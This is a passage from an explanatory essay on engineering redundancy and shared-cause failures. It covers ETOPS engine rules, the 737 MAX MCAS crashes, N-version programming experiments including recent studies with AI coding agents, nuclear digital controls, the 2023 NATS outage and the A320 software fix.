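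| 5 hours | 0.01 | 1.0 in 100 million | 1.0 in a million |

Staying closer to an airport reduces only the risk of both engines failing independently. If contaminated fuel stops both engines at once, an airport one hour away and one three hours away are both out of gliding range. Better engines reduce both risks, but halving the shutdown rate cuts independent double failures to a quarter and shared ones only to half.

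The FAA based its later rules on a similar calculation. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the 2007 rule, introduced an index of the risk that both engines fail independently:

index = L × D × E²

L is the length of the route and D the average distance to an airport, both in nautical miles. E is the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A route of 5,500 miles, an average distance of 800 miles and a rate of 0.02 give an index of 1,760. Halving the rate to 0.01 allows the average distance to rise to 3,200 miles without raising the index. The FAA therefore set 0.01 as the standard for twins approved to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport, and limits how much farther they may fly based on other systems, such as fire suppression. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to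 0.01 for a ten-hour one.

The FAA's working group also calculated how unreliable engines could be on three- and four-engine aircraft for the same risk as on a twin. With three engines, each could have about 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 20 times the rate for a twin. With four, the limit was 0.1, because the group assumed that losing three engines would destroy either aircraft, and a four-engine aircraft has more ways to lose three.

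That comparison also assumes that engines fail independently. If 1% of engine failures have a common cause, a third engine reduces the risk of losing all engines only from 2.02 to 2.00 in a million flights, or to about 1 in a million under the refined model from the first section.

### Rules against shared causes

The FAA considered more than the calculation that treats engine failures as independent. In its 2003 proposal, it said the biggest threats to safety on long flights, whatever the number of engines, were multiple engine failures from a shared cause, failures that spread from one engine to another, and running out of fuel. It cited an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had installed a part wrongly on each of them. It also cited volcanic ash over Alaska that severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747.

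The maintenance rule is meant to prevent the kind of mistake made at Eastern. For long flights by twins, an airline may not work on both engines, or on two similar critical systems, during the same maintenance visit if bad work could make them fail. If it can't avoid this, different technicians must do the two jobs, or one technician must do both under the direct supervision of another qualified person. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations, still showed the restriction in February 2026. Diversifying the maintenance in this way takes some extra labour and makes scheduling less flexible, but it doesn't require a second engine design.

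This targets only a few causes, and other rules deal with the rest. Engines have to tolerate heavy rain and hail, and airlines must monitor oil consumption and engine condition. The FAA also added a low-fuel warning, which has to come while the aircraft still has enough fuel to reach an airport. It cited two twin-engine aircraft that landed without power, one in 1983 with too little fuel on board and one in 2001 after a leak.

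But the 2007 rule exempts aircraft with more than two engines from the ETOPS maintenance programme, even though Eastern's L-1011 had three. The FAA argued that reliable engines and the extra redundancy already gave these aircraft enough protection. That argument works well for independent failures, but less well when a mechanic makes the same mistake on every engine.

Regulators can't easily measure the common-cause fraction either. At the required rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, engines have about five shutdowns in the 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA wanted before approval. In the example with a three-hour diversion, shared causes are as dangerous as independent failures when about one shutdown in 8,000 also stops the other engine. At that rate of shutdowns, it would take about 400 million engine-hours to see 8,000 of them. Regulators can therefore test how often engines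 fail, but have to rely on engineering judgement and maintenance rules for how often they fail together.

Averages can also hide a problem in part of a fleet. General Electric told the FAA that replacement parts from other suppliers might cause several engines to fail while the fleet-wide average still looked good. The FAA declined to add a rule because those parts have to meet the same standards. When an airline's shutdown rate is high, the FAA investigates whether the shutdowns share a cause, but it does not withdraw an approval because of the rate alone. In a fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, one shutdown in a year is enough to exceed a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours.

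Later accidents fit the FAA's concern about shared causes. In January 2008, ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines of a British Airways 777 approaching London, and it landed short of the runway. A year later, a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320, which landed on the Hudson River. Everyone aboard both aircraft survived. Using two different engine models might have helped the 777, but probably not the A320. Airlines do not mix models on one aircraft because they would have to stock parts and train mechanics for both, and pilots would have to handle engines that respond differently.

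### When one sensor was not enough

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer misclassifies a failure. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. The aircraft already had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, which simplified the design without saving a sensor.

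Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rule against single failures covers only catastrophic ones, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew lost control and 189 people died. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, which killed 157.

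Part of the mistake was that Boeing assumed in its analysis that the crew would work as a backup, but the same sensor fault also set off other warnings that distracted them. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to substitute crew action for proper system design. Revisions to the guidance also carry out Congress's instruction that manufacturers document pilot response times more clearly.

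Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too steep and ensured that pilots could always overpower it. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. If it needed MCAS to stay in the air, it would need a third source to settle disagreements. The crashes led regulators to ground every 737 MAX because all of them shared the same design.

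### One pilot at the controls

On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that two pilots could cover flights that now need three. This would reduce spending on the most expensive form of redundancy in the cockpit, because an airline pays for a spare pilot on every flight.

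A rule of thumb in aviation medicine shows how much the second pilot contributes. It allows a pilot on a two-pilot aircraft to have up to a 1% chance of sudden incapacity in a year, or about one incapacity per million hours. About a tenth of flight time is critical enough for incapacity to cause an immediate accident, and the other pilot is assumed to fail to take over in about one case in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one accident per billion hours, the same rate as in the certification rules.

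A sleeping pilot would be a slower backup than one awake in the cockpit. The autopilot can usually fly a cruising aircraft for several minutes, so the delay may not matter if the pilot on duty faints and nothing else goes wrong. But someone has to notice that the pilot has fainted, and the sleeping pilot has to wake up, reach the cockpit and understand the situation. If the pilot on duty falls asleep too, nobody is watching the instruments. A second pilot who is awake also catches mistakes, which happen far more often than incapacity.

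In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study it had commissioned on these operations. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that they were as safe as flying with two pilots. They identified problems with incapacity, fatigue, grogginess after waking, toilet breaks and the loss of cross-checking. EASA then turned to whether more advanced cockpits could make a two-pilot crew safer.

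EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the redundancy, as the FAA had done with twin-engine aircraft, so its finding doesn't show that one pilot in cruise would cause more crashes. Engine makers could meet that burden by counting shutdowns over millions of hours. Supporters of the single-pilot cruise had no comparable record of how quickly a sleeping pilot can take over, or of how often a second pilot prevents an accident without anyone reporting it.

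### Does redundancy also cause accidents?

Three scholars have questioned whether adding components makes dangerous systems safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add parts and connections, which can interact in ways designers and operators do not foresee. He thought accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and so tightly linked that trouble spreads before people can understand it.

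If every engine has the same shutdown rate, a four-engine aircraft has twice as many shutdowns as a twin, and each extra engine is another that could burst and damage the aircraft. In 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 after it left Singapore. Fragments cut wiring and damaged several systems, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings. After landing, the cut wiring prevented them from shutting down one of the undamaged engines. But the remaining engines and backup systems helped them land safely, so the accident supports both Perrow's account of complexity and the case for redundancy.

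The political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined near-accidents with US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), later described three ways redundancy can backfire. A backup can introduce a failure that disables the whole system, people can become careless because they expect others to catch their mistakes, and managers can use the extra protection as a reason to take more risk. The exception in the engine maintenance rule may encourage carelessness because it lets one technician work on both engines if another person supervises, and each may count on the other to spot an error.

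Extra protection in one area can lead regulators to require less in another, as happened with aircraft that have more than two engines. Before 2007, the FAA did not require these aircraft to carry enough fuel to reach another airport after losing cabin pressure, which forces them to descend to altitudes where their range is shorter. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If it lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, it could reach neither its origin nor its destination at 10,000 feet. Boeing had an interest in this result because its twin-engine aircraft competed with Airbus's four-engine aircraft. But it counted 73 losses of cabin pressure on its own aircraft between 1980 and 2000, and 33 were on models with more than two engines. The FAA responded by extending the fuel requirement to aircraft with more than two engines.

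John Downer, a sociologist who studies aircraft certification, points out that no manufacturer can test a new system for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead multiply the failure rates of separate channels. This works only if the channels fail independently, and tests can't establish that either. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners became reliable mainly because manufacturers changed designs slowly and learned from many flights and accidents.

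The accident record is strong evidence against the more pessimistic versions of these arguments. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in almost six million. British regulators in the 1960s had assumed one severe accident per million hours. The two measures are not identical, and better training, weather radar and air traffic control also contributed. Still, aircraft became much more complex over this period without becoming more dangerous. No known crash on an ETOPS flight has come from two engines failing for unrelated reasons, and the FAA reports that engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what it had once thought possible. Aircraft with three and four engines benefited from the same improvements.

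Downer's doubts are about predicting reliability in advance, so he can accept this record. The 777 came closest to testing those doubts, because the FAA created a way to approve it for long flights before it had any service experience. Boeing had to run demanding tests, show that it had removed the design flaws behind shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft, and keep reporting and correcting problems after the 777 entered service. The approval still depended on what engineers had learned from earlier twin-engine aircraft, and a system with no close predecessors would have no such record to draw on.

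## Does writing the same software several times pay?

A backup computer that runs the same program as the main one gives no protection against a mistake in that program, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. N-version programming is meant to extend redundancy to software. Several teams each write their own version of the program, and the system compares their outputs while it runs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s, and engineers have argued ever since about whether the money would be better spent on testing one program.

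The work starts with one specification, which defines what the program must do and at which points the versions will compare results. Each team writes its version without talking to the others and takes its questions to a coordinator, who sends any correction to every team. Each version must then pass an acceptance test. In operation, all the versions receive the same input, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. With three versions, the system can still produce the right answer when one is faulty, but not when two make the same mistake.

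*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains why voting on the outputs of separately written programs can be difficult. The programs round numbers differently, so the voter has to allow for small differences between their answers. Some problems also have several right answers. A railway signalling program, for example, can hold either of two trains to let the other pass. If the programs vote on each signal separately, the result could combine parts of two safe plans into an unsafe one. Designers can make the versions agree on each important decision before they continue, but the programs then need a similar structure, which may make them less diverse.

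### Airbus and Boeing

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital electrical flight controls. Ashmore and colleagues describe its two types of flight computer, which come from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has a control channel, which moves the aircraft's control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the control channel. If the two channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. With two types of computer and two channels in each, Airbus needed four separate programs. It developed all four to the strictest civil standard of the time, and treated their differences as an extra precaution rather than a reason to test less.

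By the end of 1992, the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. On one flight, an air-conditioning failure overheated both computers of one type, which came from a batch with a component that could not tolerate the heat. The computers of the other type took over. The incident supports buying computers from two manufacturers, but because the fault was in the hardware, it doesn't show whether the separate programs were worth their cost.

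The comparison between channels can also fail. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 shut down almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Taiwanese investigators found that the control and monitoring channels had been running slightly out of sync. When the pilot pressed the rudder pedals at touchdown, the channels' rudder commands differed by more than the limit. All three computers applied the same limit, so all three disconnected. The software had run for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar failure.

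For the 777, which entered service in 1995, Boeing instead used one program on three different types of processor. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computers, electrical power, hydraulics and communication. Each flight computer has processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, which need different compilers, the tools that translate a program into a processor's own instructions. A faulty compiler therefore need not affect every processor, but a mistake in the original program can. The program has about 132,000 lines, according to *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (Norris, 1995).

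Boeing also planned to have separate programs. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that it assigned three teams at its British supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write the flight-control software. A source close to the supplier told the newspaper that the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification. This slowed the work until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program for all three computers. The project was already under pressure, and the final software arrived 11 months later than Boeing first promised.

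Yeh gave a related reason, which Ashmore and colleagues summarise. On the 7J7, an earlier Boeing airliner that never went into production, separate teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that their independence was "irreparably compromised". When every team receives the same clarification, they all receive any mistake in it. The two accounts describe the same problem in different projects. Ashmore and colleagues also state that different teams wrote the software for the 777's dissimilar processors, which conflicts with the newspaper's account. They still attribute most of the difference between the channels to the processors and compilers.

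The 777 also has simpler backups. If all three flight computers fail, the pilot's commands can go directly to the units that move the control surfaces. FlightGlobal describes these units as mainly analogue. If they fail too, a mechanical link controls the stabiliser trim and two spoilers. These backups do less than the flight computers, but they don't depend on the same 132,000 lines of code.

### An experiment with 27 programs

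In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities, each working alone, write a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions and combining the results according to rules the user supplies. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

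Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody could assume that separately written versions fail independently.

Critics objected that students are not professional programmers. Bishop adds that the launch program may be close to a worst case, because its logic can hide errors. Suppose an output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly evaluates one condition as true still gives the right output whenever another condition is true. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. If those inputs are 1% of the total, two programs with unrelated internal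 errors will visibly fail together 100 times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent.

Shared failures also limited the gain in other experiments, whose programs had little scope for this effect. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors, three versions voting together still failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. Many of the programs contained nearly identical faults because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

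### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should be expected even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ (theta) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, the result is

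P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any unevenness makes joint failures more likely than the first term alone.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each program has a 20% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on any other. A single program then fails on one input in 5,000. The table compares these programs with ones that have the same overall failure rate but are equally likely to fail on any input.

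| | All inputs equally hard | One input in 1,000 is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two programs both fail | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| At least two of three fail | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 9,600 |

Voting among three programs therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 1,700 in one case and barely halves them in the other. If more than half of all programs get the hard inputs wrong, voting makes the system less reliable than a single program.

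In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. If θA and θB are the failure probabilities for the two methods, then

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, if the second team's method made a different one in 1,000 inputs hard, the two programs would never fail together. Bishop describes a small-scale case from an experiment with reactor protection programs. One program got a yes-or-no value wrong only by answering yes, and the other only by answering no, so they could not both be wrong.

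Managers can ask for different methods, but they can't be sure this will change which inputs the teams find hard. Bishop found that the choice of programming language made little difference to how often teams shared a fault. But Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla later analysed more than 36,000 programs from a programming website and found that using different languages did make failures more diverse.

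No choice of language or algorithm helps if the specification is wrong or unclear. In a German experiment with reactor shutdown software, only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. The tests had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification faults, which the teams were most likely to share.

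Program versions in later experiments shared fewer faults after the organisers improved the process. In the NASA experiment, each team asked an average of 150 questions. In a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, an avionics company, each team asked 11, and no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. This suggests that Boeing's problem was partly due to a poor specification, rather than an unavoidable result of using separate teams.

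### Three versions or one better one?

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that voting among versions improves reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Les Hatton used their data in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) to defend the method. He calculated that three voting versions would still fail far less often than an average single version, and he doubted that anyone knew how to improve a single program by as much for the same money.

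The other experiments give mixed support. After the first round of acceptance tests in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, the average triple was about 13 times more reliable than a single version, compared with four times in NASA's experiment. NASA's triples also varied widely. Between 60% and 80% masked every failure, depending on how the system was operating, but a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. A customer who orders three programs gets only one triple and can't easily tell how much it reduces failures.

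Three versions of a program cost less than three times as much as one, because they share a specification and some of the testing. Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues estimated in 1990 that three versions cost about 2.25 times as much to develop as one (range roughly 1.8 to 2.7). They estimated about 1.75 times for two versions with a test that decides when to switch to the second. These ratios came from a cost model, not from the financial records of finished projects.

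The extra 125% could instead pay for more testing and analysis of one program. Bishop gives a formula for a rough comparison. If each version has a probability p of being free of faults, the probability that at least two of three are fault-free is p²(3 − 2p). When p is 50%, this is also 50%, so the extra versions bring no benefit. When p is 90%, it is 97.2%, so testing would have to raise a single version's chance of being fault-free from 90% to 97.2% to do as well.

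This calculation understates the benefit of voting in one respect, because two faulty versions can still give correct results if their faults affect different inputs. That is also the best argument for Hatton's position. If a fault appears once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A voter can mask the same fault without anyone knowing it exists.

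The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that a fault in one version makes faults in the others no more likely. If the faults that survive good development are the ones everybody makes, extra versions add little. Van der Meulen and Revilla found that the benefit of several versions shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. Bishop concludes that diversity should supplement careful quality control rather than replace it, which is how Airbus used it.

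Separate versions can also help engineers find faults before the system enters service. In back-to-back testing, engineers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. When researchers tried this on the reactor protection programs, they found 31 of 33 known faults. They did not need to work out the right answers beforehand, which is often the most expensive part of testing. But if engineers investigate only the program that loses a vote, they can miss a fault that two versions share.

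### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from written instructions, can produce dozens of versions without dozens of teams. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with these agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents from five families, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The agents made 69 attempts, one for each combination of 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the original screening of 200 tests.

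On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs written by different companies' models in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle with the longest side as its diameter is smaller and still contains them. These programs therefore reported that the points did not fit when they did.

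Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often a majority failed. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples, and 11,844 triples had no failures. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

These averages overstate the benefit of voting, however, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures across the 48 programs, and voting is very good at removing the failures of a single bad program. Without that program, the single versions average 173 failures, and the published totals imply an average of about 123 for triples, a reduction of less than a third.

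The same totals imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any triple with two or more of these programs fails on all 419, and such triples make up about 99% of the triples that fail at all. Better screening would have helped more than voting. A random set of 200 tests has about an 8% chance of including at least one of the 419 inputs, while a set of 10,000 has about a 98% chance. If screening had rejected those 18 programs, the other 30 would have averaged fewer than 35 failures each, compared with 131 for voting triples. This assumes the testers have a reference program with the right answers, as Ron and colleagues did.

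In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found that shared failures limit the gain. They had twelve language models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or failed, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

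They measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. For each group of programs, they calculated how much more reliable a vote would be than an average member if the programs failed independently, and compared that gain with the one they observed.

| | Average reliability | Share of the possible gain | Share when one model wrote every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.88 | – | – |
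| Three versions | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Five versions | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Mixing models was more effective than mixing programming languages, and changing the model's instructions made little difference. Failures overlapped even more on inputs at the limits of a problem, such as the largest permitted size, where a backup is most likely to be needed. Programs that failed on different inputs could still have the same fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistaken approach.

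No combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached a reliability of 0.98 by itself, and the best pair of models reached 0.97. Mixing models can therefore also lower quality, as with the less accurate fertilizer model. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models available. The stronger models in their study shared fewer failures with other models, so newer ones might gain more from mixing, although stronger models also make fewer mistakes for a vote to correct.

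Both studies compare AI-written programs with each other. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, also paired AI-written programs with ones people had written before large language models were in common use. They used three short mathematical problems from a programming website and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed.

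One problem asks whether one number divides the factorial of another. Among programs selected to have an average failure rate of one in 100,000 on this problem, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than a single program failed. The factor was 119 for two AI-written programs and 407 for one of each kind. The reason fits Littlewood and Miller's model, since cases that are hard for people can be easy for AI models. On another problem, people failed about 43% of the time on three-quarters of the test cases, while commercial AI models failed on the same cases only about 2.5% of the time. For some groups of programs on that problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

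These ratios can mislead. Pairing human-written programs with programs from weaker AI models gave a ratio of more than 2.9 million in one case, but Almeida and colleagues attribute the reliability of such pairs almost entirely to the human program. The ratios also count a failure only when both programs fail, which assumes that the system can use whichever answer is right. That holds when either program can safely trigger a shutdown, but a system that calculates a payment or steers an aircraft needs a way to pick the right answer.

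### What becomes cheap, and what doesn't

Coding agents reduce the cost of writing each version, which makes up much of the cost in Laprie's ratios, but each version still costs money to validate, run and maintain. If the requirements change, someone has to check the change in every version. A regulator may also want the same evidence for each version, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

All the versions still share one specification. Besides the circle mistake, Ron and colleagues found that the original document was unclear about how to measure an angle. Two readings were equivalent in exact mathematics but gave different results under the program's rounding rules. One Gemini model's programs used a different reading from the reference program and failed as a result, though it is debatable whether these failures were mistakes.

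Boeing's teams had slowed the project by asking about this kind of ambiguity. The agents in the experiment received the specification, 15 examples and a short instruction, and had no coordinator to ask. Development is faster without questions, but each agent has to guess, and several may make the same guess. Comparing many inexpensive versions can partly replace asking questions. If 30 programs treat three points as fitting inside a circle and 18 do not, an engineer knows which part of the specification to reread. The engineer can then correct it and keep one program, without paying to run several.

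For that purpose, a dozen versions may be worth generating even if voting among them would achieve less than half of its possible gain. But comparing them can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the versions share, or a wrong requirement that they all implement correctly. Separate specifications might catch some of these errors, but Bishop warns that the specifications may not be equivalent, so that correct programs disagree.

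### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have to decide how much of this protection to require. A reactor's protection system reads temperatures, pressures and other measurements, and shuts the reactor down if they pass a limit. Older American plants do this with analogue electronics. When operators began proposing digital replacements, the NRC worried that one software fault could disable every channel at once.

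Since 1993, the NRC has asked operators to assume that such a fault occurs during each of the accidents in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault would disable a necessary safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function that is unlikely to have the same fault. This can be a different kind of equipment, or a manual action if staff have enough time, so a second version of the software is not required. The plant also needs displays and manual controls in the main control room that do not depend on the digital system.

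In 2011 guidance that Ashmore and colleagues quote, the NRC warned that N-version programming may not produce versions that fail independently if they are developed from the same requirements. The experiments raised the same concern. Canada's CANDU reactors partly avoid this problem by using two different computer systems to trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Either system can stop the reactor, so the design doesn't need a voter.

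The American industry complained that the diversity policy made digital upgrades expensive and their approval hard to predict. Operators therefore kept repairing analogue equipment as parts and experienced technicians became harder to find. Oconee in South Carolina became the first American plant with a fully digital reactor protection system only in 2011. The policy was only one reason for the delay. Operators also had little incentive to invest in plants that might close. But if digital equipment is more reliable and better at detecting its own faults, a rule that delays it also postpones those safety benefits.

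In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners relaxed the policy. Operators can still install a diverse backup, but they may now use risk estimates to argue that other measures are enough, or that the plant doesn't need an automatic backup for a particular function. The change lets them save money where a shared fault would do little harm. It also makes the decision depend on the estimated probability of a shared fault, the number software engineers have found hardest to measure.

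### One flight plan, two identical computers

Britain's air traffic control service, NATS, had a backup for the computer that receives flight plans, but the backup ran the same software. On the morning of 28 August 2023, the main computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. The software had to find the part of the route over Britain. The route contained two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in France.

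The filed plan did not list the point where the flight left British airspace, so the software searched for the next point beyond it. That was Deauville, but the software matched the code to Devils Lake, thousands of miles earlier on the route. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software could not resolve this and disconnected the computer to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

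Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, and the system held about four hours of flight data, so there was no immediate danger. But staff then had to enter new plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of about 400, and NATS restricted traffic to match. Engineers took almost six hours to restore the system. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, found that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys and estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

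A different NATS system had failed in a similar way in December 2014. A fault shut down the main flight server, and the backup, which ran identical software, shut down for the same reason. Ashmore and colleagues report that the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

A separately written backup might have handled the duplicate code correctly in 2023, because the fault lay in how this program searched the route, not in the flight plan. But the program had already processed about 15 million plans without this failure, so NATS would have had to pay for and maintain a second program for years before it was useful. The second program might also have followed the same instruction to shut down when it could not process a plan. It would have been cheaper to set the one plan aside for a person to examine and continue with the rest. NATS's supplier changed the existing software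 so such a plan would no longer stop it.

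## What does a common design save, and what happens when it fails everywhere at once?

Backup channels protect the aircraft or power plant that contains them, but they do little about a design fault that many operators share because they bought the same aircraft or software. Most operators know this and buy the same products anyway because a common design is cheaper to run. Researchers have measured the saving for airlines.

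### One type of aircraft

Airline pilots need a separate qualification for each type of aircraft, and mechanics need separate training. An airline with one type can assign any pilot to any flight, swap in any spare aircraft and keep one stock of parts. Suppose an airline needs 100 pilots a day, and each has a 3% chance of being ill. With one type, eight standby pilots are enough on at least 99% of days. If the pilots are split evenly between two types, the airline needs ten, because a standby pilot for one type can't fly the other.

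*How fleet commonality influences low-cost airline operating performance* (Brüggen and Klose, 2010) compared 28 airlines and found that those with more uniform fleets performed better. The association was stronger in larger fleets. This doesn't prove that uniformity caused the difference, since well-run airlines may be more likely to simplify their fleets.

In *Fleet Standardization and Airline Performance*, Zou, Yu and Dresner (2012) used the costs of 28 US airlines between 1999 and 2009 to estimate how much airlines save by standardizing their fleets, after allowing for wages, fuel prices, flight lengths and other differences. In 2007 Southwest flew only Boeing 737s, while American Airlines flew five families of aircraft. The estimates imply that Southwest's cost per seat-mile would have been 12% higher if its fleet had been as varied as American's, and that American's would have been 11%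 lower if its fleet had been as uniform as Southwest's.

By the same estimates, a single-model airline that replaced half its fleet with a model from another family would pay about 10% more per seat-mile, or about five weeks of operating costs every year. In return, one design fault could no longer ground the whole fleet. But, as with the 100 hospitals, the average loss stays the same if both models are equally likely to have such a fault. The extra cost is worthwhile only if losing the whole fleet at once does far more than twice the harm of losing half.

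A uniform fleet also limits revenue, because an airline can't match the size of its aircraft to each route. Zou and colleagues estimated that adding a larger 737 model would raise Southwest's profit margin from 9.7% to 10.1%, while adding Boeing 717s, a different family, would lower it to 7.8%. They found no measurable extra cost from using a second manufacturer after accounting for the number of families and models. An airline that needs two families anyway may therefore be able to buy them from different manufacturers at little extra cost.

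### Six thousand aircraft in one weekend

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft diverted to Tampa. Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports that nobody was hurt, but The Brussels Times' *Airbus* cites local firefighters who reported injured passengers.

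Investigators found that one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll, had malfunctioned. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The problem affected ELACs running software version L104 on about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320-family aircraft Airbus had delivered.

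EASA, the European regulator, issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day, warning that an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, could in the worst case overload the aircraft's structure. From the end of 29 November, airlines had to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

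Most aircraft needed only a return to the previous software version, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that technicians could reinstall it between flights in a few hours at most. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed the work, at three hours and $255 of labour each, or about $140,000 in total. The total excludes parts, cancelled flights and time on the ground.

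Some older aircraft needed new hardware, probably because their L104 computers couldn't load new software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) lists two kinds of L104 computer, one that can load new software and one that can't. Kammel and Philip's unnamed sources said about 1,000 aircraft needed new hardware, and The Brussels Times expected the replacements to take weeks. But on 1 December Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, so the early estimate was probably too high.

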